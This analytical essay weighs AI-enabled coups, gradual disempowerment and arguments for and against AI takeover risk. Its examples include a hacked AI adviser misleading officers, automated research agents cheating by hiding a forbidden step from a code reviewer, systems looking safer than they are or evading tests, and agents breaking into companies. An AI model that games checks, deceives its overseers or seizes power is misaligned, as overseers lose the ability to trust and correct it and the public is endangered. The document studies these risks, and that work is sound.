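People in a coup don't decide independently either. The political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts and interviewed participants for about 300 hours. In his book *Seizing Power*, he treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or be shot, so he wants to join the side that will win, which is usually the side that most officers join. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook explains as bluffing senior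 officers into believing that most of the army has defected. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces his argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. A broadcast creates common knowledge better than a thousand private messages, because each listener knows that the others have heard it too.

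*#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a Strategy Bridge book review by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, mentions that the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days even though all the high-level officers of the Soviet army supported it. Rabinowitz nevertheless thinks Singh, the book's author, gives too much weight to information. Soldiers took over Turkey's state broadcaster in 2016 and still lost. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the news until loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them, which suggests that loyalty sometimes matters more than expectations.

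The table shows how much difference this makes. In every row, each person complies 95% of the time on average. In the middle row, the plot looks strong 80% of the time, and each person then complies with probability 99%. The other 20% of the time it looks weak, and each person complies with probability 79%.

| How people decide | All of 100 comply | All of 10 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.6% | 60% |
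| Partly by watching how the plot is going | 29% | 74% |
| All in the same way | 95% | 95% |

Replacing 90 people with machines makes success a hundred times more likely in the top row but no more likely in the bottom row. A plotter who could control what officers believe would therefore need robots less. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues describe a plot in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell all of them at the same time that the army supports the coup. This plot requires much less of AI than a robot army does, and governments could make it harder by having officers take advice from more than one system.

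### Older ways of doing without consent

Rulers have often looked for soldiers with no ties to the people they would have to fight. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt built up a corps of slave soldiers, bought as boys from the lands north of the Black Sea. In 1250, a few months after his death, these soldiers killed his heir, and they and their successors ruled Egypt until 1517. Italian cities that hired mercenaries ran a similar risk. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to defend it, and by 1450 he had become its duke. Soldiers who don't depend on the public may soon stop depending on their employer too, and the same could be true of a misaligned AI army.

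A professional army can be more dependable. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese leadership imprisoned him and sent in other commanders and units from distant provinces. In June the army killed at least hundreds of people. The need for human cooperation can therefore fail as a safeguard even without robot soldiers.

The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money and a large, well-equipped army. The oil money made him less dependent on taxpayers, but he still depended on oil workers and soldiers. In the autumn of 1978 the oil workers went on strike and production collapsed. On 11 February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the regime fell the same day. AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on people further than oil did if it did the work of taxpayers, oil workers and soldiers.

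Surveillance used to require many people. By 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informers, together about one in 60 of the country's 16 million people. They could still follow only a fraction of what people said. Listening to an hour of phone calls a day for each of 16 million people would take two million listeners on eight-hour shifts. If software did this work for a hypothetical 10 pence an hour, it would cost £1.6 million a day.

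But East Germany's government did not fall for lack of surveillance. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities knew about the march and had thousands of armed men in the city, but local officials and commanders held them back. Better surveillance might have let the Stasi arrest more organisers beforehand, but once the crowd was in the street, the government needed people willing to shoot.

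So each part of the danger has a precedent, but all of these rulers depended on many people, who sometimes overthrew them or stood aside.

### From soldiers to suppliers

A ruler with AI would still depend on some people, because machines need electricity, repairs and chips. But AI would change who could refuse to cooperate and how quickly a refusal would take effect.

| Who might refuse | What they could withhold | When the ruler would feel it |
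|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Force | Within hours |
| Electricity suppliers | Power for data centres | Within hours or days, unless the ruler has generators and fuel |
| Technicians | Repairs to computers and robots | Within weeks or months |
| AI engineers | Corrections and new models | Within months, unless AI does their work |
| Chip makers | New chips | Within years, since existing chips go on working |

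If a coup took only a weekend, chip makers could not stop it by refusing to sell chips. Their refusal would matter to a ruler who wanted to stay in power for decades, but by then the ruler might be able to coerce them or build other factories. Foreign suppliers are harder to coerce. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, so no American president or chief executive controls the whole supply.

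AI engineers have great influence for now. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The episode shows how much the company needed its staff, but also that staff may use their power to strengthen a leader against the board meant to supervise him. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI companies will automate these engineers' work early, which would remove the people best able to notice a secret loyalty in an AI system.

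If people staging a coup needed the cooperation of suppliers instead of soldiers, the safeguard would therefore be weaker in the first days, when it matters most. A government could compensate by deciding in advance who must agree before armed machines will act. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person should command enough of these machines to stage a coup, that armies should buy from several independent AI developers, and that the machines should have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

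### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to concentrated power that doesn't require anyone to plot. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems could not run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and firms and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted.

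A purely selfish government illustrates the incentive. Suppose a school system costs £10 billion a year and raises people's earnings by £50 billion, which the government taxes at 40%. It collects £20 billion and makes a profit of £10 billion by educating people. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to £12.5 billion, the tax falls to £5 billion and the schools lose money. The government can now make a larger profit by closing the schools and building data centres. (The figures are invented.)

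Competition makes it hard to keep people in charge, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A firm that does so loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down fears falling behind its rivals. Companies that grow rich from AI can then spend the money lobbying against restrictions and shaping public opinion. People might still live well at first, but in the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, leaving people struggling to meet basic needs in a booming economy.

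Retired people are a problem for this argument. Most no longer work, yet democracies treat them rather well because they vote in large numbers, and a population living on benefits could do the same. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only while officials and soldiers accept the result, and that AI would replace officials and soldiers too. That is a fair answer, but it means that much the same safeguard protects against both the slow route and the fast one. As long as elections still decide who controls the police and the army, voters can tax AI profits and keep the schools open.

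*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption matters because, if progress stalled when AI could do half of people's work, governments would still need people for the other half, and voters would have years to change the law.

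The two routes also lead to different outcomes. A coup puts particular people in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that power might pass to AI systems whose activities serve no human aim. That isn't concentration of power in the usual sense, because it might not benefit any small group of people. But a population that had already lost its economic importance would find it harder to resist a small group that sought power.

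### Rivals, open models, armies and laws

Sceptics can point to close competition between leading AI companies as one obstacle to seizing power. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had released by late May 2026 were within about five points of each other, so a chief executive who tried to seize power would probably face rivals with similar tools. But all four companies are American, and competition between them would do less to restrain a president who could bring them under government control. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among those most likely to attempt a seizure of power.

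Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread AI capabilities more widely. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. At the present pace, a group with exclusive access to the best released model would lose its lead within months.

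The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag could really be nearly eight. Interconnects also warns that these comparisons run every model in a simple standard setup, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. For hacking, which is especially useful to plotters, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

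Even a four-month lead could be decisive if AI research sped up. At ten times the present pace, a developer would make more than three years' worth of today's progress in that time. Open models also protect people less against a monopoly of computing power than against a monopoly of knowledge. A newspaper with a good open model and a few chips could check a government's claims, but it couldn't match a company running a million copies of the same model.

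Armies may adopt autonomous weapons slowly, just as hospitals were slow to adopt complex prediction software. Davidson and colleagues note that human operators are still responsible for keeping today's military AI within the law. They also expect competition between states to speed up adoption, especially in a war. Since a few battalions can be enough to seize power, automating only a tenth of an army might already create a risk of a coup if those forces were near the capital and took orders from one person. Slow adoption on average would not rule out this risk.

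Existing law helps too. Soldiers in many countries must refuse plainly illegal orders, and American law restricts the use of the army as a police force. But courts rely on other people to carry out their judgments, so the law is weakest when the people with weapons ignore it. AI could strengthen or weaken this check. If developers trained military systems to refuse illegal orders, and the training worked, the systems might be more reliable than Xu's replacements were. But a president could also demand that the systems put his orders ahead of the law. Since copies of a model can share the same behaviour, one decision about training could replace the separate decisions of thousands of soldiers about whether to obey.

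### Restricting AI or spreading it

Narayanan and Kapoor take concentrated power seriously although they deny that AI is new in the relevant sense. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists concentrated power with inequality, mass surveillance and democratic decline among the risks that become far more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. They reason that these harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, so they can occur even if AI stays under human control. The Industrial Revolution likewise brought harsh working conditions and inequality through machines that people controlled. They think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but regard them as extremely serious.

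They therefore oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. They argue that such limits would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce them. They add that the limits would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the developers' own researchers would have the access needed to study the models' safety.

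Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a conflict remains. If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, people would want central control over it, but protecting people from each other requires spreading power and resources. For now, they recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models, and being ready to change course.

People who favour restriction answer that a model released to the public can't be recalled, and that one user may be enough to cause a disaster. If each holder of a dangerous system independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk would be 0.05% with five holders and 63% with 10,000. Governments can also monitor five companies far more easily than 10,000 users.

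The calculation assumes that one malicious user can succeed no matter how many other people have the same technology. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this because they think AI often helps defenders more, by finding weaknesses in software before attackers do, and that restrictions on dangerous materials will also work against terrorists who use AI. Their case is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because software companies can release a fix in a day while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. It therefore makes sense to restrict some abilities and share others.

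In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues propose sharing skills in planning and political strategy with the public where possible, giving defenders the first use of powerful hacking abilities, and allowing weapons research only under the supervision of several parts of government. They advise against putting all advanced AI into one central project unless other dangers make it necessary. They treat the number of organisations that build a system separately from the number of people who can stop its misuse. For example, a country could have three licensed developers and still let legislators, auditors and courts inspect each one's work.

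Nuclear weapons show that this separation doesn't happen by itself. Only nine states have them, partly because of restrictions on their spread, but an American president can order their use without anyone else's consent. Governments that restrict AI would need to limit their own leaders' control of it at the same time, and those leaders would have to agree.

### How much has to be new

People can seize power without new technology, as the East India Company did in Bengal. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. So even someone who thinks AI is entirely ordinary has good reason to fear that it will help a president watch opponents or a company buy influence.

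Novelty matters more to the claim that such power would last. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 68% of them, popular uprisings removed 11%, and another 10% gave way to public pressure for democracy. So nearly nine in ten fell because insiders turned on them or because enough other people stopped tolerating them.

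Suppose a dictator faces an invented 9% chance of such removal each year. The chance of avoiding removal for 30 years is then about 6%. If AI replaced the insiders who carry out coups, and the other dangers stayed the same, the yearly risk would fall to about 3% and the chance of avoiding removal for 30 years would rise to 40%. If AI also defeated uprisings and public pressure, the yearly risk would be about 1% and the 30-year chance 74%. Dictators would still fall ill and die, and their heirs might quarrel. Davidson and colleagues think that AI could go on pursuing a ruler's goals far into the future, but that is much more speculative than AI replacing the insiders.

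This argument requires a narrower capability than superintelligence. AI would have to do the work of soldiers, guards and officials well enough that their refusal no longer mattered, and reliably obey one person. A ruler with clever AI but no dependable robots would still need soldiers. If the robots took orders only from several independent officials, the safeguard of human refusal would largely remain, even if the robots were unlike any earlier machine. These specific conditions make the claim easier to test than most claims about superintelligence, because legislators can ask how many armed machines an army has, who can command them, and how many people would have to agree before the machines were used against the public.

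## The strongest case a critic could make

A critic of AI risk could accept that machines will one day do the work of soldiers and outthink the people who built them. Neither claim alone implies disaster, so the critic can dispute the later steps in the argument. There are at least six ways to do this, and a 2021 estimate helps show how much difference they could make.

### Where novelty enters an estimate

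In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how power would help them.

| Step | Probability | Where novelty enters |
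|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | Directly: nothing earlier had these abilities |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | Hardly: people already build what pays |
| Difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Directly: the system may outthink its testers |
| Serious harm: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Partly: people have caused losses on this scale without AI |
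| Total loss: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Directly: every remaining safeguard has to fail |
| Catastrophe: this loss ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | Not at all: this is a judgement about value |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. He was unsure of the figure even in 2021. When he tried low and high figures for the steps, the result ranged from 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. The total is now of historical interest, but the way the steps combine is still useful.

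The difficulty step relies on novelty most explicitly. Carlsmith thinks people may be unable to follow the reasoning of an agent far more capable than themselves, and that such an agent could deliberately look safer than it is. He also compares a failure to an escaped virus, which keeps spreading, whereas the harm from a plane crash stops with the crash.

If a critic persuades someone to lower either the difficulty step or the total-loss step from 40% to 10%, the total falls to a quarter, or 1.3%. Denying that AI is new could lower the total further, because it would lower several steps at once. Anyone certain that AI will never outperform the best humans at anything important could set the first step to zero.

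But it has become hard to deny that advanced AI is feasible. AI has already beaten champion debaters in typed argument. If someone now puts feasibility and incentives at 95% each and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, the total probability rises to 9%. A critic who relied on AI being infeasible has almost no argument left, while one who had argued for lowering the probability that alignment is difficult to 10% would still get a total of about 2%.

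A critic could bring Carlsmith's total down to 0.3% by lowering both 40% figures to 10%, but the two steps are connected. His main reason for thinking that serious harm might not happen is that smaller failures would warn people in time. The total-loss figure applies only if AI has done a trillion dollars of damage anyway, so those warnings must have failed. A critic who lowers the serious-harm figure because people learn from warnings therefore has a weaker case for lowering the total-loss figure for the same reason.

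Dividing an argument into more steps also tends to lower the final probability, because people hesitate to give any step a very high one. Ten steps at 75% each multiply to less than 6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps and again got about 5%, though he admits he had grown used to thinking in six.

### Forecasts without precedents

If AI resembles nothing in the past, the history of conquest can't show that it is deadly any more than the history of electricity can show that it is safe. This argument is most effective against people who are nearly certain of disaster, such as Yudkowsky and Soares.

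*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to their book by someone who thinks an AI takeover is plausible, reconstructs their central argument as follows. Developers can train AI only in situations where it can't cause a disaster, but later it will have options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it. Most of the aims it might have leave no room for humans, so it will probably have one of those. The post concludes that this reasoning is consistent with any probability of takeover between 10% and 90%.

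The last step of that argument is the weakest. Even if most possible aims are deadly, it doesn't follow that an AI is likely to have one. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges likens this step to the creationist claim that working proteins can't arise because nearly all possible proteins are useless. Proteins come from evolution and an AI's aims come from training, and neither process is a random draw.

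Grace makes a similar point about human values. Yudkowsky had argued that they are fragile because leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, might produce a future that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks terrible, but image generators trained on photographs rarely leave out the nose. A system that learned human values from many examples would be more likely to get them all slightly wrong than to omit one, as a person listing them from memory might. Nobody knows how large those errors can be before the result is dangerous.

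A commenter on the post objects that uncertainty doesn't justify middling odds. The last digit of 139! (all the whole numbers from 1 to 139 multiplied together) must be 0, because one of those numbers is 10, but someone who hasn't noticed this might give each digit a one-in-ten chance. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found reasoning about AI that is about as hard to doubt once you've seen it.

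The commenter is right about uncertainty. The comparison with arithmetic is less convincing, because anyone can check a sum in a minute, while people who have studied Yudkowsky's argument for years still reject it. So the lack of precedents undermines a forecast of near-certain doom, but it does little to weaken Carlsmith's 10% estimate, which would still make AI one of the largest dangers anyone faces. Grace, after listing her objections, also calls the risk a reasonable concern, though she can't see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely.

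### Safeguards that only software allows

The properties that make AI new also give its developers tools that no employer or government has had. Developers can interview the same AI a thousand times, changing one word each time, and then restore its memory to what it was before, which a bank can't do with a clerk. They can also log everything it does, examine some of what happens inside it and retrain it when they find a fault.

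How much these tools achieve depends partly on whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that most people still want children, usually their own. It adds that models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming.

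Barnett and colleagues think it is wrong to compare AI training with evolution. Evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network. They consider training closer to upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. This is a better comparison, though many people raised strictly have rebelled.

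Recent experiments suggest that AI can do some of the work of fixing alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests. The agents saw the scores but not the questions, and they couldn't train the model to copy a better one. A method had to make progress on every test, so one that went 80% of the way to a perfect score on two tests but made no progress on the third got zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's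 general abilities didn't count.

The agents found improvements for all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a test that no agent had known about. The improvements also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

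As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with humans was lopsided because the agents could learn from each attempt, while the human researchers had only one. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, so it overstates how good their method was. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the luckiest would score about eight points above its true level.

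A more serious limit is that people already knew how to measure all ten faults. When the agents trained a model against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so even a known fault needs several good tests. Chen and colleagues distinguish this work from problems where people can't judge an answer reliably and an automated researcher's errors might go unnoticed. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and others had hidden a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code.

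Other work supports this. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already used an agent to reduce flattery, political bias and one kind of disguised request. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used agents to study how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, a problem closer to the central worry. Their agents outperformed human researchers on that too. But Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective and less aligned solutions than single agents do, which matters if teams are to fix alignment problems.

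Carlsmith describes an older experiment that shows how testing can go wrong. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so his program tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over. When Ofria varied the test to disguise it, they evolved to speed up their reproduction only at random times, so some passed the test and continued to speed up afterwards.

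Deleting those organisms that failed the test favoured ones that passed without being safe, even though none of them planned anything. Developers who retrain a model each time it fails could produce the same result, and running the test on a million copies wouldn't reveal it. New safeguards are therefore a strong argument about faults that people can measure, but a much weaker one about hidden faults.

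### Learning between steps

Barnett and colleagues argue that people will have more than one chance to get alignment right, and they support this by comparing AI with genetic engineering for intelligence. After many generations, the engineered humans might easily defeat everyone else, but people would have had plenty of time during the earlier generations to notice problems and change course.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons that people raise as slaves. They think it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because the adults will turn on their owners anyway. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer. That is a fair complaint about the evidence, but slow growth still helps only if the young reveal how the adults will behave, so the critic has to show that they do.

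*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests how people might get from safe weak systems to safe strong ones. The first system wouldn't have to be trustworthy enough to hold unlimited power, a standard most humans would fail, according to the post. Developers would start with agents that follow instructions on research projects that would take a person a year. Those agents would build successors that people could trust with two-year projects, and so on, so that no system had to align one much cleverer than itself. Weaker agents could check stronger ones by testing them on questions whose answers only the checkers knew, such as forecasts of past events.

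Commenters object that this assumes what it needs to prove, since the first agents must already be trustworthy. One recalls an experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't tell the difference. An agent might similarly learn to write alignment plans that only look sound. According to the post, the first agents only have to behave well on projects like those they trained on. That standard is much lower, but it is still unproven that they would meet it.

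Whether the chain works depends on whether errors accumulate or get fixed. If each generation had a 98% chance of passing on its good behaviour intact, and nobody could repair a failure, the chance of that behaviour surviving would be 82% over ten generations and 36% over fifty. But if each generation found and fixed most of the faults it inherited, a long chain would be safer than a short one. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied could fix faults, at least when somebody had supplied the tests.

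The critic also needs the steps to be slow enough for people to react. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence but disputes the claim that self-improving AI will then quickly become many times more intelligent than humans. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad points out that a well-known 1960 paper extrapolated population growth in a similar way and predicted an infinite population in 2026.

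Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing in a pond gets harder once the easy fish are caught. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

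The point about linear gains is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. Every 400 points on the chess rating scale multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that keeps growing exponentially. In 2025, METR offered the length of the tasks AI can complete, which had doubled about every seven months for six years. Someone could still deny that a task twice as long takes twice the intelligence. Thorstad's point about the pond holds up better, because even researchers who expect rapid progress build it into their models.

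Thorstad argues that people who make arguments like Carlsmith's, which don't need an intelligence explosion, still have to explain how a rogue system would overcome rivals who had time to respond, and how ordinary powers such as hacking and money could disempower everyone. He notes that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of ending humanity's prospects. He also asks why people should act now, when later generations will know more. That objection is much weaker since 2024, because AI agents have started to break into real companies, but nobody has explained in much detail how AI could disempower everyone.

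The same break-ins are mixed evidence for the critic. The July attack came long before any AI could threaten humanity, as the argument from gradual steps predicts, but OpenAI had overlooked the earlier signs.

### When taking over is not worth it

An AI with the wrong aims might still have no reason to seize control. Grace remarks that ruling the universe would help her find romance, but that it is such an inefficient way to do so that the idea is laughable. She imagines an AI whose only aim is to increase Amazon's market share. People might end up buying far too much, but killing them all would never be the best way to sell them things.

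Matthew Barnett expects AI systems with their own goals to ask for legal rights, take jobs and trade. He thinks genetically engineered humans would do the same, even if they were smarter than everyone else, because they would lose a lot in overthrowing a government and both sides gain from trade.

As with a revolt, an AI system's choice between attacking and trading depends on the chance that an attack would succeed. Suppose the system values complete control at 100, peaceful trade at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It does better by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. People can raise that threshold by offering better terms of trade and lower the chance of success by improving their defences, without knowing exactly what the system wants.

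The more capable an AI system is, the more likely it is to succeed in taking what it wants by force. A system with a 95% chance of success would keep the peace only if trade gave it at least 95% of what it could take, which might leave people with very little. The East India Company began as a trading company and turned to conquest once it had the soldiers. Engineered humans are also a more reassuring example than AI, since they would grow up in families and couldn't make a thousand copies of themselves overnight.

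Several of Grace's other objections would keep the chance of success low or make control less attractive. In one, she argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Building the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human would therefore be no match for human society as a whole.

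That argument is persuasive about one AI system but not about a million, because they could share what they learn. Grace herself suspects that AI will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She adds that people may refuse AI systems the money, legal rights and trust that power usually requires. People can refuse these things, but a system that breaks into computers is already acting without their permission.

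Grace also doubts that AI will plan far ahead. Someone who cares only about winning the present game of chess has no reason to spend years making money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description, since they were trying to pass a test and stopped pursuing other things. But they looked for new ways to reach their goal, which she thought useful AI might not do. And companies want agents that can run long projects, so short planning horizons may not last.

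### Dangers people have managed

A technology can be new and still be manageable. In 1974, biologists who had learned to join DNA from different species feared that they might create new diseases, so they paused some of their own experiments. The next year, at Asilomar in California, they agreed on rules that included using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Research resumed, no epidemic followed, and by 1982 diabetics could inject insulin made by engineered bacteria. Carlsmith adds that people have largely refrained from cloning humans, and that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have.

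The nuclear record is less reassuring when examined closely. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year since 1949, when a second country tested a bomb, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Avoiding nuclear war for that long is therefore only about twice as likely with no risk at all as with a 1% annual risk.

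Biologists' handling of recombinant DNA, their term for the joined material, is a cleaner success but an odd one for a critic to cite. The danger turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, so the episode is weak evidence of how people handle a large one. The biologists also stopped first and resumed under rules, which is what many worried people want from AI companies. They could wait because no rival was about to take over their market, whereas Carlsmith expects careful AI developers to fall behind reckless ones unless they can coordinate.

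Gyges, who considers AI a roughly normal science with serious risks, concedes that AI has no equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples for governments to lock up. But he points out that training a leading model takes far too much electricity to do in a basement, so governments would need to watch perhaps five companies. That would make AI easier to manage than biology. He admits that more efficient methods could remove this safeguard.

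### The price of caution

Bostrom, who did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has since emphasised the harm of waiting for it. In a passage that Gyges quotes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will die of something and superintelligence might be able to prevent that.

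About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If superintelligence prevented all of these deaths from the day it arrived, which is the assumption most generous to the critic, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, since 0.75% of eight billion is 60 million. If superintelligence prevented only one death in ten, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for an even smaller reduction.

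So the size of the risk doesn't settle whether a delay is justified. Even on the assumption most generous to the critic, someone who accepts Carlsmith's original 5% estimate would need a year's delay to remove about a seventh of that risk for the delay to be worthwhile. A year of productive safety research might do that, but merely waiting a year would not.

Accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to build fewer of them, and Carlsmith thinks this caution plausibly did more damage than it prevented. Some precautions against AI could also concentrate power in a few hands. But precautions such as incident reports cause little delay, so the argument applies mainly to long bans.

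### How the arguments rank

Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out the danger that AI will serve the wrong people, and several of the six arguments become stronger or weaker when applied to that danger.

The argument from trade is almost useless against concentrated power, because an obedient AI has nothing to bargain for and a ruler with enough machines has less reason to bargain with anyone else. Developers can use new safeguards to search for secret loyalties, but methods like those of Chen and colleagues could also make a model more obedient to a plotter.

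On concentrated power, the critic's better argument is that change will be gradual. Armies buy machines over years, which gives legislators time to count them and limit who commands them, but a successful coup would remove the people who were supposed to learn from it. The argument that we know too little to justify concern is weaker because history has so many tyrants, though nobody knows how long one could last with AI.

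The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to worry less about concentrated power. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it did not come to rule the world. But AI might be able to collect taxes and guard prisons, which a bomb can't do. The strongest of the six arguments is that precautions can do harm, because even people who fear concentrated power have reason to oppose precautions that would leave a few companies or officials in control of AI.

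| Argument | Rank for alignment | Rank for concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Without precedents, nobody can be confident of disaster | 1 | 5 |
| Precautions have costs | 2 | 1 |
| AI brings new safeguards | 3 | 3 |
| Failures come early enough to learn from | 4 | 2 |
| People have managed new dangers before | 5 | 4 |
| AI may prefer trade to takeover | 6 | 6 |

The two top-ranked arguments on alignment hold up partly because their claims are so modest, and neither makes AI safer. Among the rest, the argument for new safeguards ranks first because experiments support it and because people can't learn from failures they have no way to detect. The argument from trade ranks last because it weakens as AI becomes more capable.

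A critic who wants to lower Carlsmith's total is therefore most likely to succeed by challenging the difficulty step. To lower that step's estimate from 40% to 10%, the critic would need evidence that methods like those of Chen and colleagues also work on faults that nobody can yet measure.
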